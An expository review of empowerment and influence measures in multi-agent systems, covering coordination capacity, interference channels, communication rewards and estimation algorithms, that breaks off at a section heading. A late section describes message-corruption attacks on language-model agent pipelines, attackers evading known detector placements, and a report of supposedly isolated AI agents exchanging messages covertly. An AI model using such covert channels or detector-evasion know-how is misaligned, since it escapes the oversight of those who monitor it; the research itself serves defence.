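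Capdepuy and colleagues illustrate strong interference with a channel that has the same probabilities as this door. They also calculated both capacities for about 1.5 million channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and coordination never more than doubled the capacity. The door reaches that limit. They found no exception when they searched channels with other numbers of actions and outcomes, but they have not proved that none exists.

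The control that agents gain by coordinating can exceed the mutual information between their actions. Suppose two people can each raise one hand, and the outcome is the number of hands raised. Independent choices give at most 1.5 bits of control, while coordinated choices give up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, a gain of 0.085 bits. This gain requires only 0.082 bits of mutual information between the two actions. In most of the sampled channels, however, the gain was no larger than the mutual information.

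If the agents coordinate through a shared signal C, the information their actions convey beyond what C already contained, I(A, B; S′ | C), never exceeds the total capacity, so the extra capacity must come from C. Joint capacity therefore measures what two agents could do under common direction. If someone else sends the signal, some of that control may belong to the sender.

The 2012 paper also puts two agents on a line of cells, where they move simultaneously and cannot share a cell. If both try to enter the same empty cell, one of them, chosen at random, gets in. Each entry in the table gives the total capacity, then the joint capacity.

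| Starting position | Each can go left or right | Each can go left, go right or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 and 2 bits | 2.50 and 2.58 bits |
| One empty cell between them | 2 and 2 bits | 2.92 and 3 bits |
| Two empty cells between them | 2 and 2 bits | 3.17 and 3.17 bits |

Two agents that start out touching can block each other, but if each has only two moves, they lose no capacity, because their four combinations of moves still lead to four different results. If they can also stay put, their nine combinations lead to only six arrangements, and a coordinated pair can avoid using several combinations that have the same result.

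Based on such cases, Capdepuy and colleagues expect agents that maximise their information to start coordinating spontaneously, or to move to places where they don't interfere with each other. A single time step cannot test this prediction, because agents have no time to establish a signal or move away. Capdepuy and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the results carry over to worlds with memory, partial sensing or more than two agents.

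### Crowds of agents that seek empowerment

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv had already simulated larger groups in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). They began with two agents on an 8 × 8 grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of the other's, with some noise. The agents had L-shaped bodies of various sizes, and a move that would have made them overlap had no effect.

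Seeing more of the other agent raised empowerment only if the two could collide, and collisions didn't raise it if the agent couldn't see the other. The paper concludes that agents gain from interacting and sharing information. But the values were under 0.02 bits, and they were for what Capdepuy and colleagues call blind empowerment, which averages over all starting positions instead of treating the starting position as known. With this averaging, an agent's final position on a wrapping grid gives no information about its last move, so there was almost no control to begin with. Collisions create a link between the move and the other agent's relative position. An agent that knew where it started could infer its move from its new position, and collisions might well reduce its control more than they increased it.

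In a second experiment, up to about 100 agents moved at random, and each sensed only how many others were nearby. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because moving rarely changes the reading in a nearly empty world and agents can hardly move in a packed one. When the calculation used the agent's current reading, the density at which empowerment peaked depended on the sensor's range. Blind empowerment, which ignores that reading, peaked at the same density for every range.

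In the third experiment, agents sought empowerment instead of moving at random. A thousand agents moved on a 100 × 100 grid, and each sensed the number of agents in the 7 × 7 square around it. After every million moves, the researchers used all the moves so far to recalculate the empowerment of each possible reading. On its turn, an agent moved wherever it would get the reading with the highest empowerment. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents, and in some periods the clusters pulsed between high and low density.

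No arrangement lasted. Each agent in effect assumed that the others would behave as they had on average, but every recalculation changed everyone's behaviour and made those averages less accurate. Some structures reinforced the behaviour that produced them, and empowerment rose for a time before the agents moved on. In the run plotted in the paper, empowerment stayed below 0.007 bits throughout. Very small differences in empowerment can therefore organise a crowd if the agents consistently act on them.

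### Treating other agents as noise

Listing every action and outcome is impractical for bodies that move continuously, so Shah and colleagues borrowed the interference channel from radio engineering. In this model, several transmitters send to their own receivers over the same medium, and each receiver also picks up the other transmitters. In their version, each agent is a transmitter and its own future sensor reading is the receiver.

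Their procedure repeats the following steps:

1. Let the simulated world run forward with every agent idle, and calculate how much a small change in each agent's actions would alter each agent's later state. This linearises the world, so that effects are proportional to actions and simply add up.
2. Give every agent a random plan of action with limited power, meaning the average squared size of its actions. For each agent, count the effects of everyone else's plans as noise, on top of the noise in its own sensor.
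3. Replace one agent's plan with the plan that conveys the most information to its own sensor, taking the other plans as given. Do this for each agent in turn, and repeat until the plans stop changing. They are then in a Nash equilibrium, and the information each agent conveys is its empowerment.
4. Choose a real action for each agent. An "egoistic" agent takes the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest, and an "altruistic" agent maximises the empowerment of another agent instead.

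The smallest example has two agents that each influence a single number. Each has a signal power of 10, its sensor has a noise power of 1, and half of the other agent's power reaches the sensor as interference. For real-valued signals with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, the capacity is:

C = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

The fraction is the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio used for radio links in *Signal Processing and Optimal Resource Allocation for the Interference Channel* (Hong and Luo, 2012). An agent on its own would have a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 10/1) = 1.73 bits. The other agent adds interference of 5, which lowers the capacity to ½ log₂(1 + 10/6) = 0.71 bits.

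Increasing power hardly helps if both agents do it. If both double their power to 20, each gets only ½ log₂(1 + 20/11) = 0.75 bits, and no further increase in their power could take them past 0.79. But if only one doubles its power, it gets 1.06 bits and the other falls to 0.47. Each agent therefore does best by using full power whatever the other does, even though this mostly cancels out what the other is doing.

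### Dividing power between several directions

An agent that can influence more than one aspect of its future must also decide how to divide its power among them. The best division is called water-filling, because the available power is spread like water poured into a tank whose floor is higher where there is more noise. The depth at each point is the power to use there, and places where the floor rises above the surface get none. Interference from other agents raises the floor, so a change in one agent's plan can change the best plan for everyone else. This is why step 3 of the procedure is called iterative water-filling.

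Suppose our two agents can each divide a total power of 10 between two directions, both with a noise power of 1. If half of each agent's power reaches the other as interference, then in the only equilibrium each agent splits its power evenly and has 1.28 bits. Each would have 1.73 bits if they used separate directions, but this isn't an equilibrium because either agent could get 1.80 bits by moving a quarter of its power into the other's direction. *Cooperative game theory and the Gaussian interference channel* (2007) warns that iterative water-filling can lead to results far below the best available.

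Now suppose the interference is twice the other agent's power. There are then two equilibria in which the agents use separate directions, since either agent can take either direction. An even split is also still an equilibrium, but it gives each agent only 0.54 bits. If both agents start in the same direction and adjust at the same time, they both switch to the other direction, then both switch back, and continue this way indefinitely. If they take turns, the first to adjust switches to the other direction, and neither changes after that.

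These are instances of a general result. In *The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm*, Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa (2008) prove that an equilibrium always exists. If interference is weak enough relative to each agent's influence on its own receiver, the equilibrium is unique and the iteration converges to it. Shah and colleagues rely on similar conditions from Wang's *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (2025). Wang notes that updates can cycle or diverge under strong interference, and that averaging each new plan with the previous one can damp the oscillations. Averaging doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium when there are several.

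Shah and colleagues' two experiments don't test whether the iteration converges. Each agent's sensor reads only one angle, so the agent's best plan puts all its power into the pattern of actions that moves that angle most. This pattern doesn't depend on what the other agents plan to do, so the iteration finds the only equilibrium after one round. Agents that sensed both their position and their heading could face the harder case, in which they have to divide their power.

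Treating the other agents as noise is also optional. Hong and Luo report that information theorists have shown that very strong interference need not reduce capacity at all, because a receiver can decode the other signal and subtract it. In the single-number example, this becomes possible once the interference is at least 11 times the other agent's power. Each agent could then have its full 1.73 bits, whereas the formula that treats interference as noise gives 0.06. *A Game-Theoretic View of the Interference Channel* (2011) calls treating interference as noise suboptimal in most cases, and *Shannon Meets Nash on the Interference Channel* (2010) works out equilibria for agents that may use any encoding and decoding method.

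Decoding requires each agent to know the other's code and to observe many repetitions. Two animals that meet by chance are unlikely to satisfy these conditions, so it is reasonable to model a stranger's actions as noise. This model is less suitable for partners who know each other's habits, and it likely understates how much control they have.

### Linked pendulums and a divided flock

In Shah and colleagues' smaller experiment, two pendulums hang side by side, and an elastic tendon joins their tips. Each agent can twist the hinge of its own pendulum and sense that pendulum's angle. Over a horizon of 1.3 seconds, empowerment is high near the upright position, presumably because a pendulum balanced there is unstable, so a small push has a large effect.

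When one of two egoistic agents was much stronger, it usually raised its own pendulum and held it upright, while the tendon restrained the weaker one. If their strengths were similar, both could raise their pendulums together, although each then generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair. Below a maximum torque of about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither got its pendulum upright.

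Shah and colleagues describe the shared success as cooperation, but neither agent gave any weight to the other's empowerment. They also count a pendulum as "up" if it is within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, a generous standard for balancing.

When the right-hand agent was altruistic and maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left pendulum got upright over a much wider range of strengths than with an egoistic partner. If the right-hand agent was stronger, the left-hand agent could be weaker and still get its pendulum upright.

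In the flock test, 125 agents had only local contact with each other. Average empowerment fell steadily when the agents followed only the alignment rule, and stayed substantially higher when each agent maximised its own empowerment. The two opposing streams emerged gradually from random headings. The agents first formed thin filaments, then a single band that wrapped around the periodic space.

The agents may split because of the alignment rule. When an agent's neighbours share its heading, the rule turns it back whenever it deviates. If half of them are heading the opposite way, the pulls of the two halves roughly cancel. An agent heading against all of its neighbours is like an upright pendulum, because the rule amplifies any small turn it makes.

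This would also explain the behaviour of a flock of 100 in which 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and it moved in the opposite direction to the other 99, which aligned with one another. They gave up much of their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. The leader gained sensitivity to its own turns, but nothing in the measure ensures that it would want to fly against everyone else.

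The calculation is feasible for large groups because distant agents barely affect one another. In the flock of 125, the average influence of one agent on another was about 700 times smaller at distances of 1.8 to 3.5 units than at shorter ones, and it was practically zero at the longest distances. The computation needed for each round grows with the square of the number of agents if it includes every pair, but it could skip most pairs.

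### Small actions and idle neighbours

In a linearised model, another agent can drown out your actions but cannot block or reverse them. With the stairwell light, however, Ben can reverse the effect of Ann's switch. If a and b are 1 for a raised switch and 0 for a lowered one, the state of the light is a + b − 2ab. Linearising around two lowered switches drops the product and leaves a + b, the number of raised hands in the earlier example. If Ben tosses a coin, Ann has 0.5 bits in the linearised model, although she really has none. Their joint capacity in that model is 1.58 bits, although a light that can only be on or off allows at most 1 bit.

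Shah and colleagues recalculate the linear model at every time step, so it reflects the agents' current state, including how hard the tendon is pulling. Errors come from changes that could occur within the horizon, such as collisions or large swings, and should be small only if the actions are small.

Their procedure also makes two different assumptions about the other agents. When it measures empowerment, it assumes they all act at random with full power. When it chooses an agent's next real action, it assumes they all do nothing. Neither assumption holds in the simulation, where all agents act at the same time, each to maximise its own empowerment or another agent's. The Nash equilibrium is therefore between the random plans used to measure empowerment, and the agents' actual behaviour need not be an equilibrium of any kind.

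The pendulums move in steps of a hundredth of a second, so ignoring the other agent's next action probably makes little difference to any single decision. It could matter more over many steps, because a weak agent that anticipated being held down might move early to prevent it. The dominance and cooperation in the pendulum experiment arose among agents that did not anticipate one another. Charlesworth and Turner partly addressed this problem in their flocks by adjusting the alignment that agents expected until it matched the resulting alignment. Similarly, each pendulum agent could predict the others' next actions from their actual control rule, repeating the calculation until predictions and actions agreed.

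## Communication channels between agents

When Ben tossed a coin to set his switch, Ann lost all control of the light, but she got her full bit back if she could see his switch before setting her own. Seeing it helped only because she let it change her choice. Agents often affect one another through what they see or hear and how they respond to it. We can measure such effects with the capacity of a channel from one agent's actions to another's.

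### What can arrive, what can matter and what is used

Suppose a harbour master can hoist any one of eight flags, four red and four blue, each with a different symbol. The captain of an approaching ferry can tell all eight apart but responds only to the colour, docking at the north pier for red and the south pier for blue. The harbour master hoists the same blue flag every day.

Let M be the flag the harbour master hoists, V the flag the captain sees and A the pier the captain chooses. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how much the harbour master communicates:

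| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much can arrive? | max I(M; V) | 3 bits |
| How much can matter to the captain's choice? | max I(M; A) | 1 bit |
| How much does the harbour master use? | I(M; A), with the flags actually hoisted | 0 bits |

Both maxima are over the probabilities with which the harbour master might choose each flag. Doubling the number of flags would let 4 bits reach the captain, but the captain would still use only the colour to choose between two piers, so only 1 bit could affect that choice. If the captain learned to use the symbols to choose among four piers, 2 bits could affect the choice. Neither change would make the harbour master hoist a different flag.

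The 1 bit is also a capacity, which is the most the harbour master can convey given the captain's habits. If the captain docked at the north pier for only one of the eight flags, the harbour master could still convey a full bit by hoisting that flag half the time. Hoisting all eight flags equally often would convey only 0.54 bits.

### Rewarding agents for their influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with an extra reward for changing what other agents do. After each action, an agent k considers the other actions it might have taken and predicts how another agent j would have responded to each. Averaging these responses, weighted by how likely k was to take each action, gives j's behaviour as it would look to someone who didn't know what k had done. The reward is the difference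 between this average and j's response to the action k really took:

c = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ], summed over all other agents j

Here sⱼ is what j can see of the state, and D[p ‖ q] = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution p differs from q.

Suppose the harbour master hoists a blue flag on 90% of days and a red one on the rest. On a blue day, the captain is certain to go south, compared with an average probability of 0.9, so the reward is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. On a red day, it is log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. The average is 0.47 bits, which is the mutual information between flag and pier. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information in general, so an agent is rewarded for the communication it actually uses, and a harbour master who always hoists the same flag gets no reward.

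The influence reward was tested in two simulated games in which agents gather apples. Each agent does better in the short run by acting selfishly, but all do better if they cooperate. In both games, agents with the reward eventually collected more in total than either ordinary agents or agents that could see each other's actions but lacked the reward. In one of the games, Harvest, agents without the reward hardly learned anything.

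In the other game, Cleanup, one agent rewarded for influence learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could then infer from this movement that there was an apple it couldn't see. The agents had not been given a communication channel, but moving and standing still worked as a binary code.

In a second experiment, the agents could also send each other symbols. The influence reward applied only to the choice of symbols, and the agents' other actions earned only the game's own reward. In Cleanup, training worked best when the choice of symbols earned no game reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can influence others through its actions without cooperating, for instance by getting in their way. They argue that symbols are safer because a listener trained on its own reward can ignore any that don't help it. This is a good argument while the listener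 keeps learning, but a listener that has stopped learning can be misled by a sender whose interests have changed.

### Transfer empowerment

A reward for used communication can conflict with the task. If the south pier is always the right one, the harbour master should always hoist a blue flag, but the influence reward is highest when half the ferries go north. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, therefore rewarded potential influence instead. Their measure, transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from agent k's action to agent j's next action:

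T(k → j) = max I(Aᵏₜ; Aʲₜ₊₁ | sₜ), over all policies of agent k

The harbour master's transfer empowerment is 1 bit, even if the same flag is up every day, because the captain would respond to a red one. When Salge and Polani introduced transfer empowerment in 2017, they used the other agent's sensor reading as the output, which would give 3 bits here. Van der Heiden and her co-authors used the other agent's action instead, because they wanted agents that respond to their partners. Agents that train together often learn to expect particular behaviour from each other, and then fail when a partner does something else.

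*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks in which a speaker that cannot move guides a listener to a target by sending one symbol per time step. The simple task has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so each symbol can stand for a colour. The challenging task has six landmarks that look alike and only five symbols. In the hard task, the listener can't see the landmarks and must also avoid six obstacles, so the speaker does better to give directions, such as "left" or "stop", than to name a landmark.

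The table shows the average distance from the target after training (lower is better) and how often listeners hit obstacles. The baseline is a standard training method with no reward for influence.

| Training method | Simple: distance | Challenging: distance | Hard: distance | Hard: obstacle hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Social influence reward | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
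| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment helped in the hard task, made little difference in the challenging one, and nearly doubled the distance in the simple one. The last result conflicts with the paper's aim of a reward that doesn't interfere once agents have found a good strategy. In the 2020 experiments, transfer empowerment had only slightly lowered the success rate on a similar simple task, where listeners reached the target in 91.1% of episodes, compared with 92.0% for the baseline. On a harder task, it had raised the success rate from 40.5% to 61.1%.

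The comparison with social influence is less informative. Van der Heiden and her co-authors added transfer empowerment to the baseline method, which lets agents share information during training, and compared the result with a version of social influence that trains each agent separately. This difference in training may explain part of the gap. The learning curves also average only three training runs.

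When trained listeners received the same symbol for several steps, those trained with transfer empowerment moved almost exactly as the symbol directed. One symbol made them wait, an action that baseline listeners never used. The 2022 paper describes this as nearly perfect control by the speaker, and notes that the measure doesn't depend on whether a response is good. A listener that obeyed every symbol and always walked into obstacles would score just as high.

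Calculating transfer empowerment for every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large groups, so the 2020 paper also tried joint capacity as a substitute. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, they succeeded in 95.9% of episodes with joint capacity, 89.9% with transfer empowerment and 80.5% with the baseline. But joint capacity doesn't measure responsiveness, so two agents that can't perceive each other may have a high joint capacity even though their transfer empowerment is zero.

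### Signalling without listening

To judge whether agents have learned to use a communication channel, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if receiving a message changes its behaviour compared with receiving none.

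Most measures in use at the time tested only for signalling. One, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games with two-way messages and found cases where the messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. The agents had no reason to signal, and the pattern was a by-product of the task and how their neural networks were built. An observer who looked only at the messages would have concluded that the agents were coordinating.

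Measuring the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action can also miss communication that is taking place. Suppose the captain follows the colour code at high tide and reverses it at low tide. If both tides and both colours are equally common, and colour is independent of tide, the captain goes to each pier half the time whichever colour is flown. Although the captain uses the flag to choose a pier every day, the mutual information is zero when computed over all days and 1 bit when conditioned on the tide.

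Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. They hold the situation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and record how the listener's action probabilities change. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action for that situation and average over many situations. This gives the correct answer of 1 bit for the captain who watches the tide.

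The 2020 review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports that high causal influence is necessary and sufficient for positive listening. It can't be strictly necessary, because the calculation weights messages by how often the sender uses them. If a harbour master always hoists the same flag, the causal influence on a captain is zero, however attentive the captain is. If we replace the sender's message frequencies with the weights that maximise the mutual information in each situation, we get transfer empowerment.

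Positive listening is also a weak requirement, since a single message that makes any difference satisfies it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) adds a graded version, positive listening with sensitivity, which can distinguish a captain who responds only to colour from one who also uses the symbols.

### Influence and the capacity to be influenced

The harbour master's 1 bit of influence depends on the captain's willingness to respond. Abel and colleagues call an agent's capacity to be influenced its plasticity. They define it as the largest directed information from the agent's observations to its actions, over a chosen set of environments. This is the formula for closed-loop empowerment with actions and observations swapped. If Alice and Bob are each other's environment, each one's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's empowerment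 over Bob equals Bob's plasticity towards Alice.

The result follows directly from the definitions. It means that if Bob ignores Alice, she has no empowerment over him, whatever her abilities. It also means that any method that raises one agent's transfer empowerment over another makes the second agent easier to steer. The listeners in van der Heiden's work benefited from being easier to steer because the speaker knew where the target was and shared their reward.

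Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity limit each other when we measure both over the same period. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns to speak, ten times each, and choose one of two words each time. The influence of Alice's words on Bob's plus the influence of his on hers equals the mutual information between the two sequences, which can't exceed 10 bits. If Alice chooses her words by tossing a coin and Bob repeats each one, she has all 10 bits of influence and he has none.

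This limit applies only to what they say. If both choose their words at random and remember what they hear, each learns 10 bits from the other, although neither influences the other's words. Abel and colleagues mention that plasticity could be defined by changes in an agent's internal state instead of its actions. This definition would count all 3 bits for the captain if the captain remembered which flag was flying.

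### Chains, hubs and bottlenecks

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) possible directed links, or 20 for five agents. The number of links is a poor measure of how much information can get from one agent to another, because many messages have to pass through relays.

Suppose X is a message, Y is what a relay passes on, and Z is what the final receiver does. Z depends on X only through Y. There are two ways to break down the information that Y and Z together carry about X:

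I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

Once we know Y, which is what the relay passed on, the original message X gives no further information about Z, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. I(X; Y | Z) can't be negative. Therefore I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y), and by the same argument from the other end it is at most I(Y; Z). A chain of any length can carry no more information than its weakest link.

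When one agent relays messages between two others, the chain may carry less information than either link alone. Suppose each link passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong 10% of the time, so each has a capacity of 0.53 bits. If the relay simply repeats what it hears, the final answer is wrong 18% of the time, and the capacity of the chain is 0.32 bits. The relay can bring this close to 0.53 bits by collecting a long coded message, correcting the errors and encoding it again, but this takes time.

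Two links can each carry information but carry none when one follows the other. Suppose the message is a number from 1 to 4. The first clerk can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, so he passes on 1 for the first pair and 3 for the second. The next clerk notes only whether the number he receives is odd or even. Each clerk alone has a capacity of 1 bit, but together they convey nothing, because 1 and 3 are both odd.

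In a network with a central hub, we also can't add up the capacities of different pairs. Suppose four agents communicate only through a hub that can forward one bit per round to one of them. Each agent can send 1 bit per round to any of the other three if everyone else is silent. The capacities of the 12 sender-receiver pairs add up to 12 bits per round, but the network delivers only 1. As with Ann and Ben's switches, each pair's capacity assumes that the others don't use the shared resource. If the hub broadcasts to everyone instead, a single bit reaches three receivers, and adding up the capacities counts it three times.

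To find a bottleneck, we can divide the agents into two groups and look at the links that cross from one to the other. If the links are noiseless and separate, the information that passes between the groups in a round can't exceed the total capacity of those links. For example, suppose two teams of five have links in both directions between all teammates, and one link each way between the teams. This network has 42 directed links, but if each carries 1 bit per round, one team can send the other only 1 bit per round. A one-way ring of ten agents has only 10 such links, and each half of the ring can also send the other half 1 bit per round.

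Relays also cause delay. If each link takes one time step, the channel to an agent four links away has zero capacity at a horizon of three steps.

### Hand-overs between language-model agents

Some AI systems now consist of several language models that pass work to one another. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for scientific computing. Some of its agents choose a statistical method, others write code for it, and another assesses the results so that the system can choose better next time. If the code runs a different method from the one chosen, the system attributes the results to the wrong method.

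The paper defines "system empowerment" as the mutual information between the chosen method and the outcome. Because this definition involves no maximisation, it is effective empowerment in the terms used here. By the argument about chains, any hand-over that loses information about the choice limits the whole system. The designers therefore added checkpoints, one of which compares the finished code with the method originally chosen. This check helps because it gives the original choice a second route to the result, so the system is no longer a simple chain.

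However, mutual information wouldn't reveal that a coding agent consistently swapped methods A and B, just as it isn't lower when a choice always comes out wrong.

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a message is false. Checking every message takes time and sometimes blocks good ones, so MESA ranks the directed channels between agents by how much damage a corrupted message could do. It ranks the channels on each of eight features and averages the ranks with equal weights. Six features describe a channel's place in the network, such as the share of shortest paths that run through it and whether there is another route. The other two measure how much accuracy falls, in test runs without any attack, when the researchers remove the channel and when they replace its messages with uninformative filler.

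To test the ranking, the researchers rewrote the messages on one channel at a time to be relevant but wrong, and let all the agents continue as usual. An attack succeeded if it made a correct final answer incorrect. The main tests used 20 customer-service tasks in which one agent sees the database, another knows the company's policy, and a supervisor depends on both.

The damage was concentrated in a few channels. The most vulnerable 20% accounted for 59% of successful attacks. The table shows what share of successful attacks started in the channels that each method ranked highest:

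| Ranking method | Top 10% of channels | Top 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Network features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Network position alone was barely better than chance, and most of the improvement came from the test runs. Ranking channels by the actual attack results would have covered 39.6% with the top 10%, so MESA came fairly close to the best possible score.

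Li and colleagues then added an automatic detector that blocks messages unsupported by the receiver's other evidence. Placed on MESA's top 20% of channels, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on randomly chosen channels and 34.0% on all channels. Accuracy without attacks was 93.3% with MESA's placement, 97.4% with random placement and 90.9% with the detector on all channels. The detector failed to prevent most attacks in every case, so it is a greater limitation than its placement.

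The ranking is less useful when agents have other ways to check what they hear. In customer service, about 35% of attacks succeeded when the agents formed a chain, but only about 10% when every agent could talk to every other. The ranking is also less useful against an attacker who knows which channels have detectors and can use the others. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking, and 58.3% when the attacker also knew where the detectors were. Placing the detectors at random among the top four channels lowered the success rate of the better-informed attackers to 47.8%, but raised that of the others to 12.8%.

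### Declared and actual channels

MESA scores a channel only if another agent uses its message before the system produces its result. This excludes links that appear in the system's diagram but that no task ever activates, which could otherwise get a high score just for their position. The rule makes sense for ranking the channels that ordinary work depends on, but it can miss a channel that matters only in unusual situations. For example, removing a fire alarm that nobody has ever used would not change anyone's day, but the alarm still has a high capacity to influence people because a false alarm would empty the building. MESA's test runs measure how much a system uses a channel, while an attacker is interested in how the receiver would respond to a message it has never received before.

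Agents may also communicate through undeclared channels, as the agent in Cleanup did with its movements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages with each other.

Two agents' behaviour can be correlated without an undeclared channel between them, because both may be responding to something else that they can see. A better test is to close the declared channels, vary one agent's actions at random and check whether the other agent's behaviour changes. Any consistent change shows that a channel remains. Finding no change is weaker evidence that there is no channel, because the second agent may respond only to a signal that the test never produced.

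## Computing and estimating the measures

The noisy channels in the earlier examples were simple enough to calculate their capacities by hand. For other channels, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It requires the probability of every outcome for every action. For most agents, these probabilities are unknown or too numerous to list, so researchers estimate mutual information from samples.

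### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Suppose an agent can pull a worn lever or leave it alone. Pulling it opens a gate half the time, and the gate stays shut if the agent does nothing. To find the capacity of this channel, the algorithm works through the following steps:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate the overall probability of each outcome, p(s′), and how far each action's outcomes depart from it: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over all outcomes.
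3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result hardly changes.

With even choices, the gate opens 25% of the time. Leaving the lever alone has d = log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, and pulling it has d = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits. Their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information. Step 3 then lowers the probability of pulling from 0.5 to 0.464, because its results are less distinctive.

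| Round | Probability of pulling | Mutual information | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.311 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 bits | 0.381 bits |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 bits | 0.359 bits |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.321 bits | 0.345 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits |

The mutual information approaches the capacity from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. The capacity can't exceed the largest d, so the error is at most the gap between the last two columns. *The channel capacity of the ribosome* (2023) applies the algorithm to a biological channel and uses an upper bound in this way to decide when to stop. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, stop when a round changes the result by less than a chosen amount. This is simpler but doesn't guarantee that the remaining error is small.

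Skipping the algorithm and assuming that the agent uses all its actions equally often can give a figure much lower than the capacity, as with the harbour master's eight flags. The problem can get worse at longer horizons. In a small world with a trap, Jung and colleagues found that using all action sequences equally often conveyed 1 bit over one step but only 0.19 bits over five, because most of the longer sequences ended in the trap. The capacity was 1 bit at both horizons.

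### Why the cost explodes

An agent with five actions has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences of ten actions, and each further step multiplies that number by five. On the open grid, ten-step sequences can end in 221 cells. With noise, the table for a single starting cell would have about 2.2 billion probabilities, and the algorithm would go through all of them in every round.

Continuous states make the computation even harder. Jung and colleagues draw sample outcomes for each sequence and calculate how likely every other sequence was to produce them, so the number of comparisons in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Ten steps would require about 95 trillion comparisons, even with one sample per sequence.

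Without noise, we only need to know which states the agent can reach, so Salge and colleagues try a random sample of action sequences and count the different final states. This count can be too low but not too high. If a random sequence is equally likely to end in any of ten states, 50 samples will usually find them all. If it ends in one state 91% of the time and in each of the other nine 1% of the time, even 100 samples find only 6.7 states on average, which gives about 2.7 bits instead of 3.3.

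Another approach is to assume that outcomes have bell-shaped distributions, as Shah and colleagues do when they use water-filling. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) avoid sampling by passing the mean and variance of the agent's actions through a neural network that predicts the next state. They tested this only on a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, where empowerment was highest with the pendulum upright and still.

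When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to learn a model of them, and the model's errors affect the empowerment estimate. Jung and colleagues predict several steps ahead by feeding each average prediction into the next step. They note that this tends to underestimate the variance, but consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use. Over longer horizons, it would make actions look easier to tell apart than they are and so overstate empowerment. Model errors can also lead to underestimates. Salge and colleagues note that a model may treat part of the world as noisy only because the agent has not explored it, so the agent may avoid places where it would have had plenty of control.

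### Guessing the action from the outcome

Researchers commonly use two kinds of estimate that don't require listing every sequence. One trains a decoder, usually a neural network, to guess the action from the outcome. If q(a | s′) is the probability that the decoder gives to the action really taken, then:

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s′)

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, and the outcome always reveals which one it chose. The true mutual information between action and outcome is 2 bits. A perfect decoder gives a bound of 2 + log₂ 1 = 2 bits, while one that always assigns the right action a probability of ½ gives 2 + log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Gregor and colleagues trained their agents with a bound of this kind.

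*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that the bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the actions, given the outcome, and the decoder's estimates of them. A poor decoder therefore understates influence. A decoder tested on its training data can overstate influence, because it may have memorised the data. The bound also requires H(A), which is easy to calculate for a robot whose policy we know but often not for a person.

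Training can adjust the agent's action probabilities to raise the bound as well. The result is then a lower bound on empowerment.

### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

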